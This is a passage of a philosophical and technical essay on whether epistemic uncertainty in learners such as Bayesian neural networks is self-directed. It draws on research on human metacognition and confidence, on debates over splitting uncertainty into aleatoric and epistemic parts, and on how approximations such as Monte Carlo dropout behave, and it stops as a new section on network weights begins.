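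The 3.3 degrees also seem less to be about the model itself when we read them alongside the guess of 12 degrees. Together, the two numbers mean that the temperature at the second spot has about a 68% chance of being within 3.3 degrees of 12. Although the centre of that range came from the reading and its width came from the formula, it is a range of possible temperatures at the second spot.

Engineers can still use the width by itself to find where the learner lacks data, as they do when deciding where to put the next thermometer. This shows that the width carries information about the learner, which nobody disputes. But their instruction could equally well be "measure where the temperature could be many different things", which doesn't mention the learner.

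### Certainty about the world and confidence in an answer

A better argument starts from a different quantity, confidence, which Pouget, Drugowitsch and Kepecs (2016) define in *Confidence and certainty* as the probability that a decision or proposition is correct, given the evidence. They use "certainty" for all the other probability distributions that the brain encodes over what it perceives and thinks about, and argue that neuroscientists have confused these two things the brain might calculate.

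*Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024), a review of research on how people judge their own performance, illustrates the difference with a striped pattern that a person must classify as tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. Suppose the person's best estimate is 2 degrees clockwise, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 degrees. The answer "clockwise" then has a 69% chance of being right. If the best estimate is 8 degrees clockwise, with the same standard deviation, the chance is 98%. The person is equally certain of the tilt in both cases but much more confident of the answer in the second.

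Bang and Fleming used this difference in a 2018 brain-imaging experiment. People watched moving dots, then saw a boundary line and had to say which side of it the motion pointed to. The experimenters varied how coherently the dots moved, which affects certainty about their direction, and how hard the boundary made the choice. Activity in visual and parietal areas followed the coherence of the dots, while activity in a region at the front of the brain followed confidence in the choice. As Fleming acknowledges, coherence is also a property of the display, so the visual areas may have been responding to the dots rather than to uncertainty about them.

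Fleming says certainty has a "world-centered" frame of reference and confidence has a "self-centered" one, because whether confidence in an answer is correct depends partly on what the answer was. Its correctness therefore depends partly on one of the person's own mental states, which Fleming considers enough for a basic kind of metacognition. He cites Carruthers and Williams for this test, though they use it to argue that monkeys may not need metacognition to opt out.

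Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't obviously apply to epistemic uncertainty. In Pouget and colleagues' terms, a spread of belief over coins or temperatures concerns certainty, while confidence is closer to the probability a classifier gives its chosen label. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, used its confidence ratings for its answers to decide whether to press the buzzer. Fleming's Scientific American article *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* compares this to human self-knowledge.

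There is also a simple way to take the self out of confidence. Suppose a classifier answers "cat". Its answer is right if and only if the picture shows a cat, so

P(my answer is right | evidence) = P(it is a cat | evidence)

The coin program can do the same. If it guesses that it has the heads-biased coin when the odds favor that coin 9 to 1, its confidence in the guess is 90%, which is the probability it already gives to that coin. Fleming accepts that in some tightly controlled tasks confidence is only a "minor transformation" of uncertainty about the world, so he regards the opt-out tests used with animals as ambiguous.

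But the substitution works only if the system still has its answer and judges it by the evidence that led to it. After a chemistry exam, a student may be confident that they got question 7 right but not remember what they wrote. They can't replace "My answer to question 7 was right" with a claim about chemistry, because they no longer know which claim it would be. They have to reason from facts about themselves instead, such as having revised that topic and usually doing well on it.

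### Treating one's own answer as evidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, build a mathematical model of a milder version of the student's situation. A person sees dots drifting left or right and says which way they are moving. One noisy sample of evidence determines the answer, and another determines how confident the person feels about it. The samples might come from separate pathways in the brain, or the second might be what remains of the first after some forgetting. Either way, the part of the system that rates the answer has incomplete access to the evidence that determined it.

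Write *d* for the true direction, *a* for the answer and *x* for the evidence available to the rating. The rating then follows from

P(*d* | *x*, *a*) ∝ P(*d* | *x*) P(*a* | *x*, *d*)

The first factor on the right is what the rating's own evidence indicates about the dots. The second is how likely the person was to give this answer if the dots moved in direction *d*. To calculate it, the system needs estimates of how noisy its decisions are and how much noise the two samples share.

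Suppose the two samples are equally noisy, each indicates the correct direction 84% of the time, and their noise has a correlation of 0.6. The person answers "right", but the evidence available to the rating is exactly neutral. In that case, the person would answer "right" 69% of the time if the dots were moving right and 31% of the time if they were moving left. Confidence in the answer should therefore be 69%, because the person's own answer is evidence about the dots. Fleming and Daw get a figure of about 0.7 in their simulation.

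If the rating's evidence instead points to the left as strongly as a typical leftward sample would, the chance that "right" is correct is 12% based on that evidence alone. Taking into account that the person answered "right" raises this to 34%, which is still below 50%, so the person suspects a mistake.

Fleming and Daw compare this with two simpler models. In the "first-order" model, one sample produces both the answer and the confidence. In the "post-decisional" model, more evidence arrives after the answer.

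| Model | Evidence behind the rating | Can confidence fall below 50%? | Does the answer count as evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | The sample that produced the answer | No | No |
| Post-decisional | That sample and some later evidence | Yes | No |
| Second-order | A separate but related sample | Yes | Yes |

Noticing one's own errors is weak evidence of reasoning about oneself. Someone who presses "left" and then sees the dots more clearly can tell that "left" was wrong by thinking only about the dots. The second-order model's distinctive prediction is that giving an answer should change people's confidence and make it more accurate.

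Some evidence supports this. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, which Fleming and Daw describe, people judged whether a word solved an anagram they had studied. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when they reported it after deciding than when they reported it between seeing the word and deciding. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which information about one's own action improved confidence judgements. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after an answer, but this appeared in only one of those two experiments, and the drop in the anagram experiment was not statistically significant.

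A later judgement also leaves more time to think, which could explain part of the improvement. Extra time less easily explains the results of an experiment that used magnetic pulses to stimulate the part of the brain that prepares movements. Pulses that conflicted with the person's response lowered confidence in correct answers and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy did not change. Fleming and Daw describe this result only as potentially consistent with their model.

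The second-order model's output is still the probability that the dots moved right, so "it is a cat" can still replace "my answer is right" in the result, but not in the reasoning that produces it. To answer the transparency argument, anyone who thinks an uncertainty estimate is self-directed has to show where the system goes from the world to itself. In this model, it does so when it uses its own answer and an estimate of its own noise as premises.

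Those premises can themselves be false. In one set of simulations, Fleming and Daw fixed the true noise at a level that makes decisions right about 75% of the time and varied only the system's beliefs about its noise. This produced a range of patterns of overconfidence and underconfidence. A system that puts its accuracy at 84% when it is really 75% is wrong about itself, even though its model of how dots move may be complete and accurate.

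Fleming and Daw point out that the calculation is the same as the one for judging somebody else's answer. This limits how much self-awareness we can read into it. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, before he realised that he was the shopper. His earlier thoughts were about himself, but he didn't know it. Similarly, a second-order system has to represent a decision-maker that happens to be itself, but it doesn't have to represent that decision-maker as "me". Its premises are self-directed in the sense used here, because they concern its own states, but they fall well short of what most people mean by self-awareness.

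Standard classifiers don't meet even this condition. When a network chooses between two labels and reports the probability of the more likely one, that probability can't fall below 50%, because the same output supplies both the label and the confidence. The coin program is first-order for the same reason. A separate network trained to predict the classifier's errors is a different case.

### What people believe about their own minds

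Fleming argues that human confidence also depends on a "self-model", a set of partly unconscious beliefs about what makes one's own thinking go well or badly. People are more confident that they will remember a word if they see it in larger type, though the type size doesn't help them remember it. In another experiment, false feedback about how people's scores compared with others' changed their confidence in later decisions, but not their accuracy or speed.

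The false feedback is the stronger evidence. A large word might feel easy to read, and a person could respond to that feeling without any belief about memory. But telling someone they scored lower than other people gives them no information about the next set of dots, so it is hard to see how it could lower their confidence except by changing what they expect of themselves.

Confidence may also be about oneself in a way that has little to do with being right. According to Fleming, some researchers now think that confidence reflects the probability that one would make the same choice again. When a visual illusion biases people's choices, their confidence often follows the bias. People can also be confident that they prefer one painting to another, even though there may be no correct answer. If this proposal is right, the substitution fails completely, because "I would say 'cat' again" is a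 prediction about the speaker, and it would be true of someone who reliably mistakes foxes for cats.

### Monitoring without thoughts about thoughts

A more moderate view is that a system can respond to its own ignorance without representing it as ignorance. Its main defender is the philosopher Joëlle Proust. In The Brains Blog's *How does metacognition work?*, she considers someone who feels that they know a name but can't yet recall it. They can't be inspecting the name in their memory, since they haven't found it. She attributes the feeling to features of the search itself that predict whether it will succeed.

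The psychologist Asher Koriat identified several such features, including how long the search takes to produce anything, how long it lasts in total, and how many competing answers it brings up. Koriat calls this information about the "vehicle", meaning the process that carries a thought, as opposed to the thought's content. Similarly, an examiner who doesn't speak the candidate's language could judge from the pauses and restarts that an answer was probably poor. These cues can mislead. For example, partial information can create a strong feeling of knowing a name even when the information is wrong.

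Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, calls the use of such cues "procedural" metacognition and contrasts it with the "conceptual" kind, which relies on beliefs about oneself and the task. In the procedural kind, unconscious rules of thumb turn the cues into a conscious feeling, such as that a problem is difficult or that an answer looks right, and this feeling guides what the person does. Experience adjusts the rules, so someone whose slow answers have tended to be wrong comes to feel doubt when an answer comes slowly.

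If there are two kinds of metacognition, young children might have the procedural kind before they can describe their own knowledge, and several studies suggest that they do. In one, by Proust, Markus Paulus and Beate Sodian, children aged three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then tried to pick the right object from four. They rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly.

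Another study found that three-year-olds could skip hard trials at the right moments, and that this ability did not correlate with their scores on tests of whether they understood other people's false beliefs. Lyons and Ghetti found that three- to five-year-olds' skipping paralleled their reports of confidence, which seems to count against a separation between the two. However, they had first taught the children words for feelings of uncertainty, and this may have helped the children put into words a signal they were already using.

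Goupil and Kouider tested children too young to say anything useful about their confidence. Babies aged 12 and 18 months watched an experimenter hide a toy in one of two boxes. After a delay with the boxes behind a curtain, the babies pointed to one and searched it. The toy was out of reach in a concealed pocket, so the researchers could measure how long each baby kept searching. Persistence depended on both the length of the delay and whether the baby had chosen correctly. Proust argues that if memory strength were the whole explanation, only the delay should matter.

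That last step is doubtful. Two babies can wait equally long and have memories of different strength because one paid more attention when the toy went into the box. The baby with the stronger memory is more likely to choose correctly and also has more reason to keep searching. Its persistence could come from a firm belief about the toy, without any monitoring of the memory.

The studies of older children have a similar limit. They give good evidence that children can act on uncertainty before they can report it, but Carruthers also expects this, since he thinks acting on uncertainty requires only degrees of belief and an appraisal of risk. To favour Proust over Carruthers, a study would have to show that the children use a feature of their own processing other than the strength of a belief about toys or animals.

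### Proust's answer to Carruthers

Carruthers has objected that Proust's use of the word "metacognition" "completely trivializes the notion." If predicting and correcting one's own processing counts as metacognition, then the systems that control our movements and combine our senses are metacognitive too. The same worry arises for machines, because much ordinary software checks and corrects its own operations.

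Proust replies with two restrictions. First, the activity under control must have an informational goal, such as remembering, learning or finding something out. Someone at the edge of a stream normally wonders "can I jump?", which is a question about the stream and their legs, rather than "do I know enough to jump?". Second, the monitoring must produce conscious feelings that the whole person or animal can act on or ignore. When the brain combines sight and touch, it gives more weight to the more reliable sense, but the person has no say in this.

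A novelist who commented on the blog post asked why darkness shouldn't count as metacognitive, since people adjust to how well they can see by slowing down or turning on a light. The novelist also imagined someone to whom every scene looks perfectly lit, and who can tell that they are seeing badly only from the feeling of squinting. Proust agreed that this feeling would be metacognitive, but said that darkness is not, because it is part of the scene and a person can learn to reach for the switch in the dark without assessing their own vision. She also does not count the narrowing of the pupil in bright light, because its function is to protect the eye, not to gain information.

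This exchange makes her view more precise. Dim light reaching the eye can affect behaviour either as a feature of the world or as a strain in the process of seeing, and only the second is procedural monitoring. The novelist remained unconvinced that any experiment could tell the two apart, but Proust thought neuroscience could in principle do so by tracing which procedure the brain uses.

Proust also argues that Carruthers has moved towards her position. In earlier work he explained animals' uncertainty by the rewards they stood to gain or lose. He has since accepted that satisfying curiosity is itself rewarding for animals, which will choose an option that tells them whether food is coming even if it gets them less food. Proust asks how an animal knows that it has something to find out, and how much. She thinks that if it measures the gap in its information against some standard, Carruthers'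 "questioning" attitude is nearly the same as procedural metacognition. Carruthers could still reply that the size of the gap is just the number of places where the food might be.

### What a processing cue would be in a neural network

Proust's full account excludes any program without conscious feelings. If we set the feelings aside and keep the rest, a processing cue in a neural network would have to be a feature of how the network arrived at its output, it would have to predict success, and the system itself would have to use it.

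Many networks lack the most obvious human cue, which is how long an answer takes. A standard image classifier passes every picture through the same layers, so easy and hard pictures take the same time. A possible substitute is the depth at which the answer settles. For one picture, "cat" may be the top label from the early layers onward, while for another the top label may switch between "cat" and "fox" until nearly the last layer. The number of labels still in contention halfway through would correspond to Koriat's competing answers.

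One could test whether such a cue adds anything by comparing pictures with the same final output, say 90% "cat". If the pictures on which the system settled late turn out to be foxes more often, the history of the processing contains information that the output lacks. If the system also learns from its past errors to hold back on such pictures, it is doing something close to what Proust describes.

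The layer at which an answer settled is a much better candidate for a processing cue than disagreement within an ensemble, because the layer is not a claim about cats at all. Disagreement appears to pass the test above, since the same average forecast can come with a lot of it or very little, and it also looks like a count of competing answers. But as with the two coins that had the same forecast, this difference can belong to the content of a second-order prediction. Each member's output is a claim about the picture, and the spread of those claims can be read as a wider claim about the picture.

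The other difficulty concerns how the disagreement among an ensemble's members is used. In many applications the ensemble doesn't use it at all. An engineer reads it and decides what to do, so the engineer, not the ensemble, is monitoring the ensemble.

### Representing one's own noise

In *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025) go further than Proust by proposing that the brain represents how noisy its own representations are. A first-order representation is about the world, such as the tilt of a picture on a wall. A higher-order representation is about a first-order one, and might represent how reliable the perception of the tilt is.

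On their account, the brain applies Bayes' rule once to estimate the state of the world and again to estimate the noise in that first estimate:

P(noise | current estimate of noise) ∝ P(current estimate of noise | noise) P(noise)

Someone who glimpses a road sign from the corner of their eye may have a momentary impression of how clear the glimpse was. They also have an expectation, built up over years, of how clearly they see at the edge of vision. Their confidence combines the two. Winter and Peters had earlier found that mistaken expectations of this kind could explain why people's confidence in their peripheral vision does not match its accuracy.

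A higher-order representation could be wrong about a perceiver even when the perceiver's belief about the world is true. Suppose a person correctly sees a picture as hanging 2 degrees off level, but their perception of tilt is usually out by about 8 degrees. They were lucky, and a higher-order representation that puts their typical error at 2 degrees is mistaken.

The evidence that brains contain such states is still thin. Researchers can use brain scans to estimate how precisely a person's visual cortex represents the tilt of a pattern. When the representation is less precise, people's answers vary more. In a study by Geurts and colleagues that Fleming reviews, people also reported lower confidence, even when the pattern stayed the same. Peters and Azimi Asrari warn that even if noise affects people's decisions, the brain may not represent that noise.

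*Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* makes the same distinction for people's sense of having caused an event. Their judgements changed with the noise in their senses, as they would if people were estimating that noise, but turned out not to require metacognition. So when a confidence rating falls as perception gets worse, we still need to check whether metacognition is involved.

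Peters and Azimi Asrari's own evidence comes from an experiment in which people in a scanner learned to bring their brain activity closer to a target pattern. Nobody told them the target, and they saw only a circle that showed how close they were. Peters and Azimi Asrari suggest that people managed this by learning how their own brain activity varies. They trained an AI model of the kind used to generate images, which learns by removing noise, on the recordings, and found that what it learned about the noise captured differences in how well people did. This does not show that the people had learned the same thing, since they could have succeeded by repeating whatever had made the circle respond.

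The valley program stores a modest version of what Peters and Azimi Asrari are looking for, a figure of 1 degree for the random error of its thermometer. If the thermometer is worse than that, the figure is wrong, however mild the valley is. But when Chau and colleagues divide the variance of a new reading into epistemic and aleatoric parts, they put this error in the aleatoric part. The number in the calculation that is most plausibly about the system therefore counts as aleatoric under the usual division. Even this number is about the system only if the thermometer is part of the system. Someone who counted only the software as the system would treat the thermometer as part of the valley.

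## The view that the split depends on how the problem is set up

On another view, the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on choices like whether to count the thermometer as part of the system. An analyst decides what to measure, which hypotheses to consider and what further data to collect, and these decisions determine how much of the uncertainty counts as chance and how much as ignorance. If so, there may be no general answer to what epistemic uncertainty is about.

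### Chance in one analysis, missing information in another

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper for engineers who assess the safety of structures, defines the two kinds of uncertainty by what the modeller expects to be able to reduce. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory (an older form of "aleatoric") if the modeller sees no way to do so.

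*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* illustrates the idea with a coin toss, the usual example of pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty would count as epistemic. Joseph Keller's analysis, described in Physics Today's *Probability physics and the coin toss*, supports this. He proved that an idealised coin, which spins end over end without air resistance and lands without bouncing, becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite upward speed and infinite spin. The result of any real throw depends partly on how the person threw the coin, which nobody usually measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the uncertainty of a toss irreducible, but make an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of everything.

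Even if the split depends on how the problem is set up, getting it wrong can be dangerous. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators of the same design, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1% of the time. But suppose the 10% is an average over two equally likely possibilities: a good design that fails 1% of the time and a bad one that fails 19% of the time. The chance that both fail is then (0.01² + 0.19²) / 2, or 1.8%. An engineer who treated the whole 10% as aleatoric would underestimate the risk of a blackout by almost half.

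A National Academies panel reviewed a report on estimating earthquake hazards that separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The panel called it "undesirable" that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depended on which models the analysts had selected. It found no clear rationale for the separation, although the report had said that it helps analysts communicate, be disciplined and leave nothing out.

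### New inputs, richer models and further questions

In machine learning, the simplest way to move the boundary is to give the program another input. Suppose a program must tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones by the width of the cap, and half of all mushrooms with 5-centimetre caps are poisonous. The program will have 0.693 nats of uncertainty at that width however many mushrooms it trains on, all of it aleatoric. If someone adds spore colour as an input, and the two kinds always differ in colour, the uncertainty disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same effect in a diagram where two classes overlap along one axis but separate when a second is added. They ask what "reducible" means if a learner can extend its inputs in this way.

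The choice of model has a similar effect. A model that can fit only straight lines will keep making some errors on a curved relationship no matter how much data it has. The ICLR Blogposts survey reports that some researchers call the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, because even the best straight line makes these errors. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it epistemic, because someone could choose a more flexible model.

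The problem can arise with a chatbot even when the model and the kind of input it takes stay the same. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the answer depends on a dose that the user hasn't mentioned. The uncertainty seems aleatoric because nothing in the conversation so far reveals the dose, but it also seems epistemic because the chatbot could ask. The survey adapts this example from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's discussion of engineering models that take in information in stages. On their account, the uncertainty is epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking, and becomes epistemic again if the agent thinks of another question.

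*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) attributes the difficulty to the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric", which have no precise definition because it is unclear what counts as knowledge and what counts as reducible.

### Uncertainty as the expected cost of the best action

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision instead. Suppose someone must choose an action *a* without knowing some fact *z*, and a loss function ℓ(*a*, *z*) gives the cost of each action for each possible fact. The uncertainty in their beliefs *p* is then the cost they expect from the best action available:

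h[*p*] = min over *a* of E[ℓ(*a*, *z*)]

where E is the average over *z* according to *p*. If the action is to name a number and the cost is the squared error, this uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to announce probabilities and the cost is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it is the entropy. People with the same beliefs can therefore have different amounts of uncertainty, because they have different decisions to make.

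Suppose a doctor assigns a loss of 1 to treating a healthy patient and a loss of 9 to failing to treat a sick one. For a patient with a 50% chance of being sick, the best action is to treat, with an expected loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 10% chance, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.9. The doctor is more uncertain about the second patient, though entropy and variance are both higher for the first.

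The loss also affects how much of the uncertainty is reducible. Suppose the first patient's 50% comes from equal odds on a 90% and a 10% chance of being sick, as with the trick coin, and a test would show which chance is correct. Measured by entropy, the test would remove 0.368 of the 0.693 nats on average. Measured by this doctor's expected loss, it would remove none of the uncertainty, because no action would be better than treating after either result. The expected loss would be 0.1 after one result and 0.9 after the other, which still averages 0.5.

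How far uncertainty falls also depends on what data arrive and how the learner uses them. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as

h[*p*ₙ] − E(h[*p*∞])

where *p*ₙ is the learner's current prediction and *p*∞ is its prediction after unlimited further data. The average here is over the data that the world would actually produce, not the data that the learner expects. The definition needs a loss, a method of learning and a policy for gathering data, and without all three the reducible part has no definite value. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues think it is usually more useful to estimate how much a realistic amount would help.

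### Seven quantities with two names

Bickford Smith and colleagues complain that researchers have used "aleatoric" for four different quantities and "epistemic" for three. These quantities can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and the coin in fact lands heads 90% of the time.

| Name | Quantity | Value for this coin (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Uncertainty left after endless tosses | 0.325 |
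| Aleatoric | Noise in the training data, per toss | 0.325 |
| Aleatoric | Noise in the test data, per toss | 0.325, or 0.693 if the test uses a fair coin |
| Aleatoric | Average entropy of the candidate predictions now | 0.500 |
| Epistemic | Fall in the forecast's entropy after endless tosses | 0.368 |
| Epistemic | Mutual information between the next toss and the bias | 0.193 |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the forecaster's beliefs about the bias | 0, or 4.605 if the bias is in percent |

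The last row is especially unhelpful, because the entropy of a continuous quantity changes with its units. The more serious mismatch is that the mutual information for this coin, 0.193, is only about half the uncertainty that more data would remove, 0.368, although researchers often treat the two as the same. Like the 0.500, the mutual information is an average over all the biases that the forecaster considers possible, and this coin is unusually lopsided. If the coin were fair, more data would remove no uncertainty, and 0.193 would be too high.

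Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this in simulations with models almost as simple as the coin forecaster, averaging over 50 runs. With few observations, mutual information could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, but the error shrank as observations accumulated. They chose models that were certain to converge on the true process eventually, so the error had to come from the models' poor simulations of future data.

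Yet mutual information works well for choosing which examples a person should label next. It did better at this than the total entropy of the prediction, even in experiments where total entropy was the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that mutual information may be better at estimating the short-run effect, which is how much the model will learn about its parameters from the next observation. Their simulations fit this explanation, but the researchers do not claim that it holds in general.

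### Many adults and one child

Young gives a more extreme case, in which a learner's uncertainty depends entirely on where its data come from. The inputs fall into two regions. In the first, every label is a fair coin flip. In the second, every label equals a hidden bit *J*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All the training data come from the first region, but the learner must predict a label in the second.

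One can imagine a drug that makes half of all adults drowsy, at random. In children, it either always causes drowsiness or never does, and the two possibilities are equally likely. A hospital has records only for adults and wants a prediction for a child. The adult records *D* contain no information about *J*, so for any number of records

I(*J*; *Y* | *D*) = H(*J*) = ln 2 = 0.693 nats

where *Y* is whether the child becomes drowsy. A million more adults would leave this figure unchanged, but observing one child would reduce it to zero.

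Young uses the case to prove that two common statements about epistemic uncertainty can't both be true. One is that it equals the mutual-information term, and the other is that it is the part that more training data removes. If the first is true, all 0.693 nats are epistemic and none are aleatoric. If the second is true, they are not epistemic, because no amount of training data removes them. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, they must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the first statement.

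The natural way to remove the contradiction is to take "reducible" to mean reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that this works, but points out that one then has to say which data are allowed. Uncertainty then has three parts, because epistemic uncertainty splits into a sample-reducible part, which disappears with more data of the kind the learner already has, and a mechanism-reducible part, which disappears only with data from another source.

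Few researchers would defend the second statement if it were stated so literally. Young replies that they build it into their systems, for example when a program responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. A single epistemic number isn't enough to determine whether the program needs more of the same data or a different kind.

The uncertainty would also remain if children's records were rare rather than absent. Suppose one record in 100,000 is a child's. A sample of 1,000 records then has a 99% chance of containing no children, and the expected uncertainty is still 0.686 nats. Unlimited records would eventually remove it, but the hospital has only a limited number.

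More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. In one of Young's simulations, the hidden fact affected only a region outside the training data, so extra training examples gave no information about it. But they made the outcome more informative about the hidden fact, so the mutual-information term rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32.

Young gives a simpler example with two fair coins hidden under cups. A forecaster must predict the second coin and treats the first as the hypothesis. Knowing how the first coin landed would not help, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty are aleatoric. If someone then truthfully reports whether the coins match, the forecast is still 50%, but knowing the first coin would now reveal the second, so all 0.693 nats have become epistemic.

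### Replacing the two kinds with prices

Some researchers would rather drop the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. De Finetti observed that people may be uncertain because they don't know the laws of nature, because there are no such laws, or because they can't do the calculation, and that in each case they are still uncertain. *It's all in your head* (2026) draws on this to argue that a single kind of probability can describe a person's uncertainty whatever its source.

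*A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, presented at ICML 2026, builds on de Finetti's idea that a probability is a price. A forecaster who gives rain a 50% chance should be willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. An opponent called the Sceptic tries to make money from the forecaster's prices. The forecaster has to pass two tests, neither of which is defined in terms of aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

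To pass the first test, the forecaster must not be open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which the forecaster loses whatever happens. For example, if the forecaster will sell the ticket for 40 cents and buy it back for 60, the Sceptic gains 20 cents whether or not it rains. To pass the second, the forecaster must not let the Sceptic get rich over time by using a limited stock of information. Verma's essay *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which makes much the same argument, gives the example of a place where it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is right on average, and a Sceptic who ignores the season can't profit. A Sceptic who knows the season can buy tickets in summer and sell them in winter, and by staking 60% of their money each day can make it grow by about 21% a day in the long run. So whether the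 forecaster passes the second test depends on what the Sceptic knows.

Verma associates epistemic uncertainty with being unable to settle on one price, which would expose a forecaster to a Dutch book. This seems wrong in two ways. A cautious forecaster can safely quote two prices, as currency dealers do, by buying only at 40 cents and selling only at 60. And someone with the trick coin has two hypotheses but only one price for heads, 50 cents. Their epistemic uncertainty appears in the price of a ticket that pays only if the first two tosses land heads, which is worth 25 cents for a fair coin and 41 cents for the trick coin. The difference between the coins therefore remains even though the betting approach can express it without the two labels.

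Verma also argues that a learner can't measure its own distance from the truth, because it would need to know the truth, and would then state it. This would count against any view that epistemic uncertainty is a learner's awareness of its own error. But a learner can estimate the size of an error without knowing what the error is. The valley program estimates that its guess of 12 degrees is off by about 3.3 degrees, though it can't determine whether the guess is too high or too low.

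### What stays the same when the boundary moves

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty seems to be relative in the way speed is. A train passenger may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and not at all relative to the seat, but once someone has chosen a frame of reference, there is a fact about how fast the passenger is going. Similarly, the hospital's 0.693 nats of uncertainty are irreducible relative to adult records and reducible relative to children's records. Both statements can be true, and both concern the drug's effect on a child.

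In most of these examples, the uncertainty is about the same thing whichever label we give it. The program with only cap widths is uncertain whether a mushroom is poisonous, and whether we call this chance or ignorance depends on whether anyone could look at the spores. The choice of hypothesis makes more difference, because it determines what the epistemic term measures. With the two cups, the term measures what we would learn about the second coin by seeing the first. A statement about epistemic uncertainty is therefore incomplete unless it names the hypothesis.

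Who makes these choices matters to the question of self-awareness. If an engineer chooses how to divide the uncertainty in a network's outputs after the network has produced them, the division is part of the engineer's analysis, and the network may have no state that corresponds to it. The coin program, by contrast, stores its two hypotheses and the rule for updating them.

How a system uses the number can also determine what the number should measure. Suppose the hospital's program orders more records whenever its epistemic uncertainty is high, but can order only adult records. If it uses mutual information, it will keep ordering them forever. The number should instead measure how much adult records can reduce the uncertainty, which makes the correct value zero rather than 0.693. The estimate has a use and can be wrong, which is roughly what philosophers require of a representation.

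The reducible part of Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition also looks more self-directed than mutual information. It compares the learner's uncertainty now with its uncertainty later, so an estimate of it is right only if the learner will learn as the estimate assumes. Suppose a bug will make the coin program ignore the next toss. The program's beliefs about the coin may be reasonable, and the toss still carries 0.368 nats of information about which coin it is, but the program will learn nothing from it. If the program predicted that its uncertainty would fall by 0.368 nats, its prediction about itself would be wrong.

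To predict this correctly, the program would need a model of how it learns, including the bug. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a shortcut that engineers commonly take, which is to assume that the learner will update exactly as Bayes' rule requires, even when it won't. On that assumption, the coin program can calculate the fall from its hypotheses about the coin, without representing how it actually learns.

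## What Bayesian neural networks and ensembles measure

The coin program's hypotheses are easy to interpret because someone wrote them as descriptions of a coin. A neural network has millions of weights, and nobody chose any of them to describe anything. Engineers commonly get second-order predictions from such networks in two ways. A Bayesian neural network assigns probabilities to different settings of the weights, while a deep ensemble compares the predictions of several networks trained on the same task. In both cases, researchers treat the spread of the predictions as epistemic uncertainty.

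### From a prior over weights to a prediction

The Bayesian method treats a setting of the weights as the coin program treats a coin. Engineers start with a prior, commonly a bell curve around zero for each weight. Bayes' rule then works as it does for a coin, except that the likelihood of each setting *w* is the product of the probabilities that a network with those weights would have given to the labels in the training data *D*:

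p(*w* | *D*) ∝ p(*w*) × p(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *w*) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *w*)

Here *x*₁ might be a picture and *y*₁ its label. To predict the label of a new picture *x*, the method averages the predictions of all the settings according to their posterior probabilities:

p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, *w*) p(*w* | *D*) d*w*

Epistemic uncertainty is low if the probable settings give similar predictions for the picture, and high if their predictions differ. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) points out that ordinary training amounts to putting all the posterior probability on a single setting. A network trained this way represents no epistemic uncertainty, however little data it was given.

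Nobody can do the full calculation for a realistic network, because turning the proportionality in the first formula into a probability requires adding up the right-hand side over every possible setting of the weights. Even 100 weights with only ten possible values each would have 10¹⁰⁰ settings. Engineers therefore approximate the posterior, usually by drawing a few settings that they hope are typical of it.

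Monte Carlo dropout is a popular approximation. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on after training. A program might then pass the same picture through the network 50 times, with different units off each time, and treat the answers as if they came from 50 draws from the posterior.

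Dropout takes little computation, but it can approximate the posterior poorly. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with a fixed dropout rate, copying the whole dataset many times does not change the spread of the answers. A Bayesian is much surer of a coin's bias after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses than after 7 heads in 10, but dropout gives the same spread for both, because the larger dataset is equivalent to 100 copies of the smaller one. Later versions tune the dropout rate to the data, which helps, though Osband and colleagues note that there is no guarantee of how close these versions get to the true posterior.

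### What a weight refers to

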